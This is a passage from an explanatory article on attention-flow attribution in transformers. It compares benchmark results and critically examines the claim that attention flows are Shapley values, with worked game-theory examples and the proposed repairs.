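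Without that entry, plain flow beats rollout on all four remaining datasets. It beats raw attention clearly on IMDB (0.061 against 0.151) and marginally on Yelp (0.153 against 0.157), but loses slightly to it on SST-2 and AG News.

### Is the maximum flow doing the work?

The benchmark includes AttGrads, which also combines attention weights with their gradients but doesn't compute a flow. A year later, Azarkhalili and colleagues used AGF's edge weights in a different graph algorithm, PageRank, which Google's founders devised to rank web pages. In PageRank, a walker usually follows an edge, chosen in proportion to its weight, and sometimes jumps to a random node. A token's score depends on how often the walker visits it.

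The PageRank tables leave out the flow variants, but they repeat the 2025 scores for the other methods exactly, so comparing the two sets of results seems reasonable.

| Dataset | AttGrads (no flow) | PR-AG (PageRank) | AGF (maximum flow) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 0.367 | 0.412 | 0.427 |
| IMDB | 0.337 | 0.380 | 0.498 |
| Yelp | 0.423 | 0.437 | 0.429 |
| Amazon | 0.419 | 0.443 | 0.439 |
| AG News | 0.348 | 0.402 | 0.398 |

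Both graph algorithms beat AttGrads on every dataset, which suggests that tracing connections through the layers is useful. There is much less evidence that treating the weights as capacities is the best way to trace them. PageRank, which treats the weights as proportions, as rollout does, slightly outperforms AGF on three datasets. With attention weights alone, PageRank and plain flow are within 0.004 of each other on SST-2, Yelp and Amazon, and PageRank is ahead by 0.048 on IMDB and 0.029 on AG News.

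AGF's strongest result is again on IMDB, where it beats PageRank by 0.118. The gap looks smaller on log-odds, the average change in the logarithm of the predicted probability, where AGF scores −1.849 and PageRank −1.725 (lower is better). It is unclear why AGF does so well on IMDB.

The ACL version also includes GlobEnc, which builds its weights from more of the layer than attention alone and then combines them with rollout. GlobEnc beats ordinary rollout on four datasets by 0.051 to 0.128, so the omitted parts of the layer seem to matter. However, its average score of 0.366 is almost the same as plain flow's 0.364. The benchmark doesn't test maximum flow with weights like GlobEnc's as capacities, so it doesn't show whether they would improve flow without gradients.

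## Why were attention flows said to be Shapley values?

The masking benchmarks give only weak evidence that maximum flow is the best way to combine attention weights. In 2021, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky offered a theoretical argument for maximum flow, setting out to prove that attention flows are Shapley values, which game theory uses to divide credit. If they are right, attention flow has mathematical guarantees that raw attention weights lack.

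### Cooperative games

A cooperative game consists of a set of players and a payoff function. Any group of players is a coalition, including the group of all players, N, and the empty group. The payoff function v gives each coalition S a number, v(S), which is what its members achieve without the other players. The empty coalition gets zero. The problem is how to divide v(N), the payoff of the whole group, among the players.

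To explain a prediction, one can treat the input tokens as the players. A coalition's payoff might be how much the model's confidence rises when it is given only the coalition's tokens, with every other token replaced by a blank symbol. Neurons or training examples can also be the players.

In the earlier example, a review calls a film both "wonderful" and "superb". Compared with a blank review, "wonderful" alone might raise the probability of "positive" by 30 percentage points, "superb" alone by 20, and the two together by 40. The separate effects add up to 50 points, which is more than the combined effect of 40. Removing one word at a time from the full review lowers the probability by 20 points for "wonderful" and 10 for "superb", which add up to only 30.

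The Shapley value is instead based on players joining one at a time. The amount a player adds on joining is its marginal contribution, and its Shapley value is the average of that contribution over all possible joining orders.

| Order of joining | "wonderful" adds | "superb" adds |
|---|---|---|
| "wonderful", then "superb" | 30 | 10 |
| "superb", then "wonderful" | 20 | 20 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 25 | 15 |

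The two values add up to 40. For n players, the formula is

φᵢ(v) = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P)],

where R runs over the n! possible orders and P is the set of players who come before player i in R. Three players can join in six orders. In an example from Rozemberczki, Watson and colleagues (2022), in *The Shapley Value in Machine Learning*, the three players have payoffs of 7, 11 and 14 on their own, the pairs have 18, 21 and 23, and the whole group has 25. Player 1 adds 7 in four of the orders and 2 in the other two, so its Shapley value is 32/6, or about 5.3. The other two players get about 8.3 and 11.3.

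Many orders put the same players before player i, so one can also sum over coalitions. Each coalition S without i then gets a weight of |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n!, the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i.

### The properties that single it out

The Shapley value has four properties that many people would want from a fair division.

- Efficiency: the players' values add up to v(N).
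- Symmetry: two players have the same value if they add the same amount to every coalition that contains neither of them.
- Null player: a player who adds nothing to any coalition has a value of zero.
- Additivity: if one payoff function is the sum of two others, a player's value under it is the sum of its values under those two.

Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that no other rule has all of these properties. In the version of the theorem given in *The Shapley Value*, course slides by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, only one rule divides the full payoff and satisfies the last three properties in the list.

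Ethayarajh and Jurafsky mention efficiency separately and wrongly claim that the other three properties are enough to determine the Shapley value. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) describes a class of rules, the semivalues, that have these three properties but in general lack efficiency. One semivalue credits each player with the drop in payoff when that player leaves the full group. In the film review, this rule gives 20 and 10. According to the *Shapley value* entry in the Encyclopedia of Mathematics, Shapley's original list also had three axioms, but the first covered efficiency.

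### Why researchers want Shapley values, and why they rarely compute them exactly

Researchers can judge an explanation method without knowing each token's true importance by choosing properties the scores should have and proving that the method has them. Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025), in *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, connect this approach with the work that introduced integrated gradients. The four Shapley properties suit this approach. For example, an irrelevant token gets zero, interchangeable tokens get equal scores, and the scores add up to the whole payoff.

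Ethayarajh and Jurafsky add that Shapley values are unique for a given input and payoff function. Critics of attention weights had shown that different weights can lead to the same prediction, which makes it unclear which weights explain it. But Shapley values still depend on which payoff function someone chooses, so two researchers who replace missing tokens with different symbols may get different values for the same prediction.

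Shapley values are hard to compute in practice mainly because n players form 2ⁿ coalitions, and finding each coalition's payoff usually means running the model at least once. At 1,000 runs a second, a 30-token sentence would take 12 days and a 40-token sentence about 35 years. *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (2025) proves that computing them is NP-hard, or similarly difficult, for several kinds of neural network, so a fast method that always works is very unlikely to exist.

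*Verified SHAP* (Boetius, Bassan and colleagues, 2026) extends exact computation of Shapley values to more players. On networks trained on tables of data, a standard program that goes through every coalition ran out of memory on a 48-gigabyte GPU beyond about 2²⁰ coalitions, or 20 players. The paper's method puts upper and lower bounds on whole groups of coalitions at once, and it reached exact values for up to 25 players. It also took only 34 seconds on an image of a handwritten digit cut into 64 squares, because the network's output was the same for many coalitions. The difficulty therefore depends on the network as well as the number of players, but neither test involved a transformer.

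Most researchers estimate Shapley values by averaging over a random sample of orders. This takes much less computation but still requires many runs of the model. For a 512-token text, 100 orders would take about 51,000 runs. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also warn that the guaranteed limits on the error can be loose.

### The argument for attention flow

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky avoid this computation by taking the payoff from the attention graph instead of the model's output. In their Proposition 2, the players all come from one layer, such as the input tokens. A solver finds one maximum flow for the whole graph, and a coalition's payoff is the part of that flow that passes through its members. This is a fixed-flow game because the same flow is used for every coalition. The proposition states that each player's Shapley value is the total flow out of its node, which is its single-run score. It does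 not cover the per-token scores that Abnar and Zuidema originally proposed.

In the earlier three-layer example, the maximum flow from T to both inputs together was 1.0. One such flow sends 0.6 through input 1 and 0.4 through input 2, which gives the following game.

| Coalition | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 |
| Input 1 | 0.6 |
| Input 2 | 0.4 |
| Both | 1.0 |

The proof has four steps.

1. The solver runs only once, on the entire graph. Blocking player i therefore removes exactly the flow that passes through i, which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky write as |fₒ(i)|. Blocking input 1 lowers the total from 1.0 to 0.4.
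2. Players in the same layer have no edges between them, so blocking one doesn't change the flow out of the others. Input 2 still has 0.4.
3. A player therefore adds the same amount to every coalition it joins: v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) + |fₒ(i)|. Input 1 adds 0.6 whether or not input 2 is already there.
4. The Shapley value averages this contribution over all n! orders. Since it is the same in every order, the average is |fₒ(i)|.

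A game in which every player brings a fixed amount, like this one, is called additive. The film review is not additive, because "superb" adds 20 on its own but only 10 after "wonderful". Averaging over orders changes nothing in the fixed-flow game, though it is useful in the film review.

Other researchers dispute the proof. Metzger and colleagues object that players in one layer can compete for capacity elsewhere in the network, and Azarkhalili and Libbrecht object that the maximum flow may not be unique.

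The players have to come from one layer because every route through the graph crosses each layer once. In the example, the two inputs carry a total of 1.0, and so do the two nodes after layer 1 and the two nodes after layer 2. If all six were players, their outflows would add up to 3.0, although the network carries only 1.0. Outflows would then violate efficiency, so they could not be Shapley values. The second step of the proof would also fail, since blocking a node near the source leaves less flow for the nodes after it. One can still score the positions in a hidden layer if they form a separate game.

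### Raw attention and rollout

In Proposition 1, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that raw attention weights, by contrast, are not the Shapley values of any game if some player receives more attention than another. They argue by contradiction. If the weights were Shapley values, efficiency would require the whole group's payoff to equal the sum of all the weights. Each player has only one Shapley value, so if several others attend to a player, its value would have to be the total attention it receives.

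They then consider a player joining a coalition. The weights that each player gives sum to one, so a player that attends to others always adds one unit of attention. Its Shapley value must therefore be 1, however much attention it receives. Suppose "key" gives 0.9 of its attention to itself and 0.1 to "cabinets", while "cabinets" gives 0.3 to "key" and 0.7 to itself. "Key" then receives 1.2 and "cabinets" 0.8. Either word alone would give all its attention to itself, for a payoff of 1, and the two together have a payoff of 2. Both Shapley values are therefore 1, which differs from the attention each word receives.

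A player that attends to nothing, such as an input token's vector at the bottom of the graph, contributes no attention. When it is absent, the other players redistribute the attention they would have given it. Its Shapley value must therefore be zero, but at least one input token does receive attention, which is again a contradiction. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that a trivial extension of this argument also rules out rollout, but they don't give the proof.

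This argument lets attention readjust when a player is missing, while the argument for attention flow keeps the flow fixed. Eggen and colleagues repeat the claim that attention weights "provably cannot be Shapley values", but define a game in which very similar scores are Shapley values. The scores are attention weights multiplied by their gradients, as in AGF, but averaged over layers as well as heads. A coalition's payoff is the sum of these scores from the classification token to the coalition's members. Because the scores stay fixed, the game is additive, and each token's Shapley value is its own score.

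### Leave-one-out scores

Proposition 3 concerns leave-one-out scores, which measure the effect of removing a single player from the full group. Blank-out is one example. Player i comes last in 1/n of all orders, and only in those orders is its marginal contribution the leave-one-out score. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky therefore split the Shapley value into two parts:

φᵢ(v) = (contributions from all other orders) + (1/n)[v(N) − v(N∖{i})].

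For "wonderful", the order in which it comes first contributes half of 30, and the order in which it comes last contributes half of 20. Its Shapley value is therefore 25, while its leave-one-out score is 20. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky conclude that the two measures can't be equal if the first part is non-zero, which it almost always is.

That conclusion is too strong. In an additive game, a player contributes the same amount in every order, so the leave-one-out score equals the Shapley value even though the first part is non-zero. In the paper's own fixed-flow game, for example, removing input 1 lowers the payoff by 0.6, which is also input 1's Shapley value. The proposition does hold for most games whose payoff is a model's output, because a token's contribution usually depends on which other tokens are present.

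Unlike Shapley values, leave-one-out scores such as blank-out can miss redundant tokens. In Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's example, either of two vectors is enough for a correct answer. If the payoff is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, each vector has a leave-one-out score of 0 but a Shapley value of 0.5.

### What the equivalence was supposed to provide

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky recommend using attention flow alongside more traditional explanations, such as gradients, because it would inherit the Shapley value's properties. They propose using it to find where a model stops using a token. If a token has some flow in layer k − 1 but none in layer k, they infer that the model extracted all the token's information about the answer before layer k.

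They derive this from the null player property, under which a player who adds nothing has a value of zero. The converse does not hold in general, because positive and negative contributions can cancel. Flow is never negative, so in the fixed-flow game a score of zero does mean that the player adds no flow to any coalition. Concluding that there is also no information left to extract requires a further assumption about what the flow represents.

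Another proposed benefit is a principled way to score groups of tokens, such as a phrase. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky point out that adding up raw attention weights may be wrong, because one token's usefulness can depend on another. With Shapley values, one can treat the whole phrase as a single player, so that its tokens join or leave together.

Valuing several players as one usually requires a new calculation. In Rozemberczki and colleagues' example, players 1 and 2 have separate values that sum to 13.7. If they merge into one player, that player adds 18 when it joins first and 25 − 14 = 11 when it joins second, so its value is the average, 14.5. In the fixed-flow game, merging changes nothing, so a phrase's value is the sum of its tokens' flows. Phrases are easy to score this way only because the game doesn't represent any dependence between tokens.

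The third benefit is speed, because one maximum-flow computation gives the exact Shapley values of all the players in polynomial time. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky consider finding other games with this property an important direction for research.

They acknowledge that the equivalence holds only for one payoff function, the total flow through a layer. They say this flow reflects the model's confidence but not whether its prediction is correct.

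Even the connection with confidence is doubtful, and Ethayarajh and Jurafsky offer no experimental support for it. If the source is a single upper position and the weights leaving each node sum to one, the maximum flow to all the inputs together is always 1, so the total payoff is the same for a confident prediction as for a guess. If every final position is a source, the total can vary between inputs, but it still depends only on the attention weights, not on the probabilities the model assigns to its answers.

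## Does the Shapley proof hold, and can it be repaired?

The proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky holds if every coalition's payoff comes from one fixed maximum flow, but the attention weights often allow more than one. If the solver recomputes the maximum flow for each coalition, the proof fails because tokens in the same layer can compete for the same capacity. Two later papers offer repairs. Metzger and colleagues compute a separate flow for each token and add up the results, while Azarkhalili and Libbrecht change the optimization problem so that it has only one solution. Both repairs produce Shapley values, but generally for a different game from the one with recomputed flows.

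### Two readings of the payoff

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky define a coalition's payoff as the value of the flow when "only permitting flow through players in the coalition". The natural reading is that one blocks all the other players and recomputes the maximum flow for each coalition, which gives the recomputed-flow game. Their general definitions suggest the same reading, because they replace each player outside the coalition with something that can't affect the outcome, such as a vector of zeros, and the payoff describes the model's prediction from the remaining players.

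In the proof, however, the flow is "only calculated once", for the entire graph, which gives the fixed-flow game.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a node h gives 0.6 of its attention to token 1 and 0.4 to token 2. The position of interest, T, gives 0.4 of its attention to h and the rest to nodes with no route to these two tokens. If the weights are treated as capacities, up to 0.6 can flow from h to token 1 and up to 0.4 to token 2, but only 0.4 can reach h. The maximum flow to the two tokens together is therefore 0.4, and the solver may split it between them in any way. The table assumes that it sends 0.3 to token 1 and 0.1 to token 2.

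| Coalition | Payoff, fixed-flow game | Payoff, recomputed-flow game |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 |
| Token 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Token 2 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Both | 0.4 | 0.4 |

In the fixed-flow game, the Shapley values are 0.3 and 0.1, which equal the flow through each token, consistent with the proposition. In the recomputed-flow game, the first token to join adds 0.4 and the second adds nothing, because the first uses all the capacity into h. Averaging over the two orders gives each token a Shapley value of 0.2.

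### Competition for capacity

Metzger and colleagues reject the proof's second step, that blocking one player doesn't change the flow through the others in its layer. Two tokens with no direct connection can still depend on the same edge elsewhere in the network. In their example, one node gives 0.5 of its attention to each of two tokens and receives only 0.5 itself. The first token's contribution to a coalition then depends on whether the second is already a member.

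They conclude that attention flow may violate symmetry, because two interchangeable tokens can get different scores. This is correct under the recomputed reading. Either token in their example can carry 0.5 alone, so each should get 0.25, but a solver may send all 0.5 through one of them. The same problem arises in the example with h. The two tokens receive different attention weights, but each can carry 0.4 alone, so symmetry requires their values to be equal.

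The objection doesn't apply to the fixed-flow game. If the solver has sent 0.5 through one token and nothing through the other, the two tokens add different amounts to a coalition, so symmetry doesn't require them to have the same value. Metzger and colleagues criticize the proof using the reading that the definition suggests, but the proof relies on the fixed-flow reading. They word their criticism cautiously because, as they point out, the 2021 paper never wrote out its flow network formally.

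### A game that depends on the solver

Under the fixed reading, the algebra works for any starting flow. The difficulty is choosing one. As Azarkhalili and Libbrecht point out, a maximum-flow problem can have many solutions, and whenever it has two, it has infinitely many. Any weighted average of two maximum flows also respects every capacity, conserves flow at every node and delivers the same total. In the example, weighted averages of a flow that sends 0.4 to token 1 and one that sends 0.4 to token 2 can produce every split between them.

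They tested how often this happens by giving a solver the same problem in two equivalent layouts, one where flow runs from the last layer down to the input tokens and one where every edge is reversed. If there were only one maximum flow, the two results would match except for direction.

The first test used made-up capacities for three tokens and four layers. The total flow was the same in both layouts, but the flow on individual edges differed, sometimes considerably. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht then varied the numbers of tokens and layers, and the two flows never matched. They also ran both layouts on their example sentence about the smart dog and on other sentences, using each of their three kinds of capacity. The token scores differed between the layouts for every sentence.

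The scores matter more here than the flow on individual edges. Two flows can take different routes through the middle of the network and still deliver the same amount to every token. The fixed-flow game for the input tokens is then the same. But the results for real sentences show that different flows don't generally deliver the same amounts.

How much a score can vary depends on the network. With T as the only source, token 1's score in the example can range from 0 to 0.4. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht make every final position a source, which can narrow the range when the capacities are plain attention weights. If there are n tokens and the maximum flow is F, no token's score can vary by more than n − F, because the flow through the other tokens can't exceed the attention they receive in the first layer. This is why each score had a range of only 0.2 in the earlier network with two outputs.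 With gradient-based capacities, the total capacity of the first layer replaces n in this bound and may be much larger than F.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht conclude that the scores can't be Shapley values because Shapley values are unique. This doesn't quite follow, because Shapley values are unique only for a given game, and each maximum flow defines its own game. For example, a flow of 0.3 and 0.1 defines a game with those Shapley values, while a flow of 0.1 and 0.3 defines a different game. Their other criticism, that the method is not well defined, is more accurate. Two people can start from the same attention weights and get different games because they used different solvers.

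### Both objections have the same cause

The theory of flows with several sinks connects the two objections. In *Optimal Flows in Networks with Multiple Sources and Sinks*, Federgruen and Groenevelt (1986) restate two results they credit to Megiddo (1974). In both, v(A) is the maximum flow from the source into a set of sinks A. If the sinks are the input tokens, v(A) is the payoff in the recomputed-flow game.

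The first result is that v never falls when a set grows and is submodular:

v(A ∪ B) + v(A ∩ B) ≤ v(A) + v(B).

Submodularity means that a token never adds more to a large coalition than to a smaller one inside it. In the recomputed-flow game, one token can therefore reduce what another adds but can't increase it. Even when two words are informative only as a pair, such as "not" and "cute", their joint payoff can't exceed the sum of their separate payoffs.

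The second result says which ways of dividing the flow are possible. If token t receives zₜ, a valid flow exists exactly when, for every set A,

Σ_{t ∈ A} zₜ ≤ v(A).

For the two tokens, this means that neither can receive more than 0.4 and that together they can't receive more than 0.4.

Suppose a solver takes the tokens in a fixed order, sending as much flow as possible to the first, then as much as possible to the second without reducing the first token's flow, and so on. Each token receives exactly what it would add to the recomputed-flow game by joining in that order. Starting with token 1 gives tokens 1 and 2 flows of 0.4 and 0, and starting with token 2 gives them 0 and 0.4. Every order produces a maximum flow, so the average over all orders is also a maximum flow. This average gives the Shapley values of the recomputed-flow game, so they are always among the results that a single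 run could return. However, nothing in the 2021 procedure makes the solver return them.

Averaging over the orders in which tokens are served also gives a way to compute the Shapley values. The three-layer network used earlier to explain the solver has a maximum flow of 1.0 to input 1 alone, 0.8 to input 2 alone and 1.0 to both. Serving input 1 first gives it 1.0 and input 2 gets 0. Serving input 2 first gives it 0.8 and input 1 gets 0.2. The averages are 0.6 for input 1 and 0.4 for input 2. With many tokens there are too many orders to list, but one could average over a random sample. Each order would take about as much work as one ordinary maximum-flow run, since the solver can keep the flow already found when it moves to the next token. Neither Metzger and colleagues nor Azarkhalili and Libbrecht try this.

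A token's single-run score is highest when the solver routes its flow first, and lowest when the solver routes its flow last. The highest score is the token's per-token flow. The lowest is the drop in total flow after removing the token and rerunning the solver, which is its leave-one-out score in the recomputed-flow game. If the highest and lowest scores are equal for every token, the single-run scores are unique. This happens exactly when the per-token flows add up to the maximum flow for all tokens together, so that every token can have its full flow at once.

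In that case the tokens don't compete either. The recomputed-flow game is additive and has the same payoffs as the fixed-flow game, so Ethayarajh and Jurafsky's proposition is true under both readings. When the tokens do compete, both objections apply. With a single upper position as the source, attention graphs are usually far from meeting the condition. In the earlier ten-token example, the per-token flows add up to 9.55, but the upper position can send out only 1.

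### Flow games in game theory

Game theorists had also studied games with recomputed flows long before anyone applied them to attention. In *Totally Balanced Games and Games of Flow* (1982), Kalai and Zemel introduced a class of games in which each player owns edges of a network, and a coalition's payoff is the maximum flow it can send using only its members' edges. They proved that this class is the same as the class of totally balanced games.

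"Totally balanced" refers to the core, an alternative to the Shapley value for dividing a payoff. A division is in the core if no group of players could get more by leaving and working alone. Some games have no such division. As Fang and colleagues explain, a game is totally balanced if it and every smaller game formed by some of its players have non-empty cores. In a flow game, one can always find a division in the core by taking a minimum cut and paying the owner of each edge in it that edge's capacity. Kalai and Zemel's second paper, *Generalized Network Problems Yielding Totally Balanced Games* (1982), showed that many other network problems also produce games with non-empty cores.

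These results don't carry over directly to attention flow, because the tokens don't own the whole network. A token that leaves the game removes the edges into its node, but every coalition can still use the edges higher up. Game theorists call such shared edges public arcs. Research on these games continues, and *Flow Games with Public Arcs* (2026) covers the least core and the nucleolus, two other ways of dividing a payoff.

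With public edges, the core can be empty. Tokens 1 and 2 can each carry 0.4 alone, so any division in the core must give each of them at least 0.4. That would take 0.8 in total, but the network carries only 0.4. Therefore no division of the recomputed payoff, including the Shapley values of 0.2 each, is in the core.

Kalai and Zemel's proof shows where the difference comes from. It uses the fact that any totally balanced game is the minimum of several additive games. If players own every edge, each cut gives an additive game, in which a coalition's payoff is the total capacity of its members' edges in that cut. The maximum flow is the smallest of these totals. In the token game, the edge from T to h is a cut that belongs to nobody, so its capacity stays at 0.4 for every coalition with at least one token:

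v(S) = min(0.4, total capacity from h to the tokens in S).

If a third player owned the edge from T to h instead, the game would be totally balanced. The only division in the core would give that player all 0.4, since the edge is the minimum cut, but the Shapley values would be 0.27 for the third player and 0.07 for each token. The Shapley value can therefore lie outside the core even when every edge has an owner, so Kalai and Zemel's theorem can't replace the missing proof about attention flow. The tokens' values also depend on who owns the rest of the network, which a transformer doesn't specify.

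### Adding up separate flows

Metzger and colleagues avoid competition by never sending two tokens' flows through the network together. They run the solver separately for each token and define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' results:

v(S) = Σ_{s ∈ S} (maximum flow for token s alone).

A token adds its own flow to every coalition it joins, so that flow is its Shapley value. Both tokens in the example get 0.4. Per-token flow has a unique value even when several routings achieve it, so this repair also solves the non-uniqueness problem. The result is stated for decoders and encoder-decoder models, and the same argument works for encoders.

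Unlike the 2021 proposition, this repair covers the original per-token scores, but it changes the meaning of the payoff. In the example, the two tokens together have a payoff of 0.8, twice what the edge into h can carry, so no actual flow through the network has that total. Efficiency holds because the payoff of the whole group is defined as the sum of the scores.

Metzger and colleagues' network construction provides another score for a group of tokens. It takes the group as the source and finds the maximum flow for the whole set, which they describe as the set's contribution to the attention flow. For tokens 1 and 2, this gives 0.4, the payoff in the recomputed-flow game, while the Shapley game gives 0.8. The difference can be much larger for longer phrases, because the payoff in the Shapley game grows with every token added, while the joint flow from one upper position can never exceed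 1.

They call the correspondence with Shapley values trivial, and rely on their examples to show that the flow scores are useful.

### Choosing one flow with a barrier

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht keep the single run but add a penalty that makes its solution unique. First they add an edge from the sink back to the source, so that flow circulates, and give it a cost of −1 per unit. Minimizing the cost is then the same as maximizing the flow. To this they add a logarithmic barrier, a penalty that grows without limit as the flow on an edge approaches zero or the edge's capacity:

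minimize cᵀf − μ Σₑ [log fₑ + log(uₑ − fₑ)].

Here fₑ is the flow on edge e, uₑ is its capacity and cᵀf is the total cost. The flow must still be conserved at every node. The barrier weight μ > 0 sets the strength of the penalty.

The solution is unique because the penalty is strictly convex. This means that at the midpoint between two different flows, the penalty is lower than the average of its values at the two ends. On a single edge, the second derivative of the penalty is

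μ [1/fₑ² + 1/(uₑ − fₑ)²],

which is always positive. The cost term is linear, so at the midpoint it is exactly the average of the two ends. If two different flows both achieved the minimum, the flow halfway between them would also satisfy the constraints and would have a lower total, which is a contradiction. Ordinary maximum flow has only the linear term, so the midpoint is merely as good as the ends.

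In the example, one can find the solution by hand if the penalty covers only the two edges into the tokens. As μ tends to zero, the total flow tends to its maximum of 0.4, so if token 1 gets x, token 2 gets 0.4 − x. The barrier then selects the x that maximizes

log x + log(0.6 − x) + log(0.4 − x) + log x.

The first two terms come from token 1's edge and the last two from token 2's edge, which has a spare capacity of 0.4 − (0.4 − x) = x. Setting the derivative to zero gives 4x² − 3x + 0.48 = 0, and the only solution below 0.4 is x ≈ 0.23. Token 1 therefore gets about 0.23 and token 2 about 0.17.

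In the recomputed-flow game, each token gets 0.2. The barrier gives more to token 1 because its edge has a larger capacity, even though neither token can use more than 0.4. If the two edges had equal capacities, as in Metzger and colleagues' example, the barrier would divide the flow equally and match the recomputed game.

The barrier's scores also depend on edges that never limit the flow. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht's network has edges from the input tokens to a shared sink, each with a capacity of 2 in this case. If the penalty covers these edges as well, the scores become about 0.22 and 0.18. The maximum flows don't change, but the penalty now counts each token's flow twice. Azarkhalili and Libbrecht report identical scores from their two layouts once they use the barrier, but this comparison doesn't reveal the dependence, because reversing an edge doesn't change its penalty.

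| Method | Token 1 | Token 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-run flow | 0 to 0.4 | the rest | 0.4 |
| Shapley values of the recomputed-flow game | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Separate flows (Metzger and colleagues) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| Barrier on the two token edges | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.4 |
| Barrier that also covers the added sink edges | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.4 |
| Rollout | 0.24 | 0.16 | 0.4 |

With any positive μ, the barrier keeps the flow on every edge strictly below its capacity, so the total flow falls slightly short of the maximum. To keep the error below ε, Azarkhalili and Libbrecht recommend a μ of at most ε/(2m), where m is the number of edges. For a 12-layer model with 512 tokens and an ε of 0.01, that limit is about 1.6 billionths.

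The uniqueness result also assumes that some flow is strictly between zero and capacity on every edge. Gradient-based capacities can break this assumption. If all the edges leaving a node have zero capacity, no flow can enter the node either, and the penalty on its incoming edges is infinite. One has to remove these dead ends before running the solver.

Azarkhalili and Libbrecht use the barrier to make the flow unique, then prove that the scores are Shapley values with almost the same argument as in 2021. Both proofs use a flow computed only once, so the barrier repairs the argument for the fixed-flow game. They don't cite Metzger and colleagues, and the competition objection still applies. If we removed token 1 from the example and solved the barrier problem again with a very small μ, token 2's flow would rise from 0.17 to nearly 0.4.

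Uniqueness is a weak reason to prefer the barrier, since other rules also select a single division of the flow. Federgruen and Groenevelt describe one that Megiddo studied in 1974. It makes the smallest amount any sink receives as large as possible, then the second smallest, and so on. This rule gives the two tokens 0.2 each, as the recomputed-flow game does. But in the three-layer network it gives both inputs 0.5, whereas the recomputed-flow game gives them 0.6 and 0.4. Each rule defines a fixed-flow game in which its scores are the Shapley values, and the attention weights give no reason to choose one rule over another.

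## What does the Shapley equivalence show?

The equivalence between attention flows and Shapley values shows very little about how a model uses its input, because any list of scores consists of the Shapley values of some game. The meaning of the values depends on the payoff function, which here is an amount of flow in the attention graph. A token's effect on this flow can differ greatly from its effect on the model's output.

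### Any list of scores qualifies

Take any scores s₁, …, sₙ, one for each token, and let a coalition's payoff be the sum of its members' scores:

v(S) = Σ_{i ∈ S} sᵢ.

Token i adds sᵢ to every coalition it joins, so its average contribution over all orders, which is its Shapley value, is also sᵢ.

This proof works for any scores. For example, "key" has three letters and "cabinets" has eight. If a coalition's payoff is its total number of letters, these counts are Shapley values and have all four properties that make Shapley values attractive, but they don't explain why a model predicted a singular verb.

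The fixed-flow game has this form, with the flow through each token as its score, and so do both repaired games. Metzger and colleagues add up separate maximum flows and write that this sum "trivially qualifies as a Shapley value". Azarkhalili and Libbrecht define a coalition's payoff as the sum of its members' outflows. Their barrier selects one set of scores, but the Shapley part of the proof would work for scores from any other rule.

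### Attention weights and leave-one-out scores

The same construction contradicts Proposition 1, in which Ethayarajh and Jurafsky claim that unequal attention weights can't be the Shapley values of any game. In the earlier two-word example, "key" receives 1.2 units of attention and "cabinets" receives 0.8. If the payoffs are 1.2 for "key" alone, 0.8 for "cabinets" alone and 2 for both, the Shapley values are also 1.2 and 0.8.

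The proof wrongly uses efficiency to determine the payoff function. Efficiency determines only the payoff of the whole group, which is 2 here, not the payoffs of smaller coalitions. The proof also assumes that the remaining players redistribute their attention when one leaves, and the proposition needs to state this restriction on the payoff explicitly. Proposition 2, about attention flow, instead keeps the flow fixed when a player leaves. Applying each rule to both kinds of score removes the contrast between the scores.

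| Scores | Shapley values if nothing readjusts | Shapley values if the rest readjusts |
|---|---|---|
| Attention received: 1.2 and 0.8 | 1.2 and 0.8 | 1 and 1 |
| Flow through two tokens that share an edge of capacity 0.4: 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.3 and 0.1 | 0.2 and 0.2 |

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky say that rollout scores can't be Shapley values either, but rollout from a single upper position is itself a maximum flow. If the solver happens to return that flow, the rollout scores are Shapley values by their Proposition 2.

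Proposition 3, about leave-one-out scores, fails for additive games. An example is v(S) = |S|, where a coalition's payoff is its number of members. With three players, each player adds 1 to the payoff regardless of the order in which they join, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Removing any one player lowers the payoff from 3 to 2, so each player's leave-one-out score is also 1.

The two scores are equal whenever a player adds as much on average in the other orders as it does when it joins last, even if the game isn't additive.

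### What a score of zero guarantees

Ethayarajh and Jurafsky introduce the null player property with the example of a token that never affects the prediction when masked, whichever other tokens are masked. That token is a null player if the payoff is the model's output. In the fixed-flow game, however, a null player is a token with no flow, and neither condition implies the other.

A token can have flow without affecting the output. If we set all the weights of a model's final classifier to zero, the model gives the same answer to every input, so no token affects the output. But the attention weights don't change, so the flow scores don't either.

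A token can also have no flow and still affect the output. In the earlier three-layer network, one maximum flow sends everything to input 1 and nothing to input 2. Input 2 is then a null player in the fixed-flow game, although rollout gives it a share of 0.36 and masking it could easily change the prediction.

If every attention weight is positive, as softmax ensures apart from rounding, zeros of this kind always depend on which maximum flow the solver returns. Every token in an encoder then has a route to the upper position, so its per-token flow is above zero. In a single run from that position, rollout is one of the maximum flows and gives every token a positive amount. The barrier also keeps the flow on every edge above zero. The guarantee about null players therefore applies almost only to tokens that a mask hides completely.

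A payoff that comes from running the model gives a more useful guarantee. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, analyze a version called Baseline Shapley, with the payoff

v(S) = f(x_S; x′_{N∖S}).

Here f is the model's output, x is the real input and x′ is a baseline input, such as a sentence of unknown-word symbols. The model receives the coalition's tokens from x and the rest from x′. Subtracting f(x′) gives the empty coalition a payoff of zero without changing any Shapley value. A token that never affects the output has a Shapley value of zero. The values add up to the difference in output, f(x) − f(x′), whereas flow scores add up to an amount of flow.

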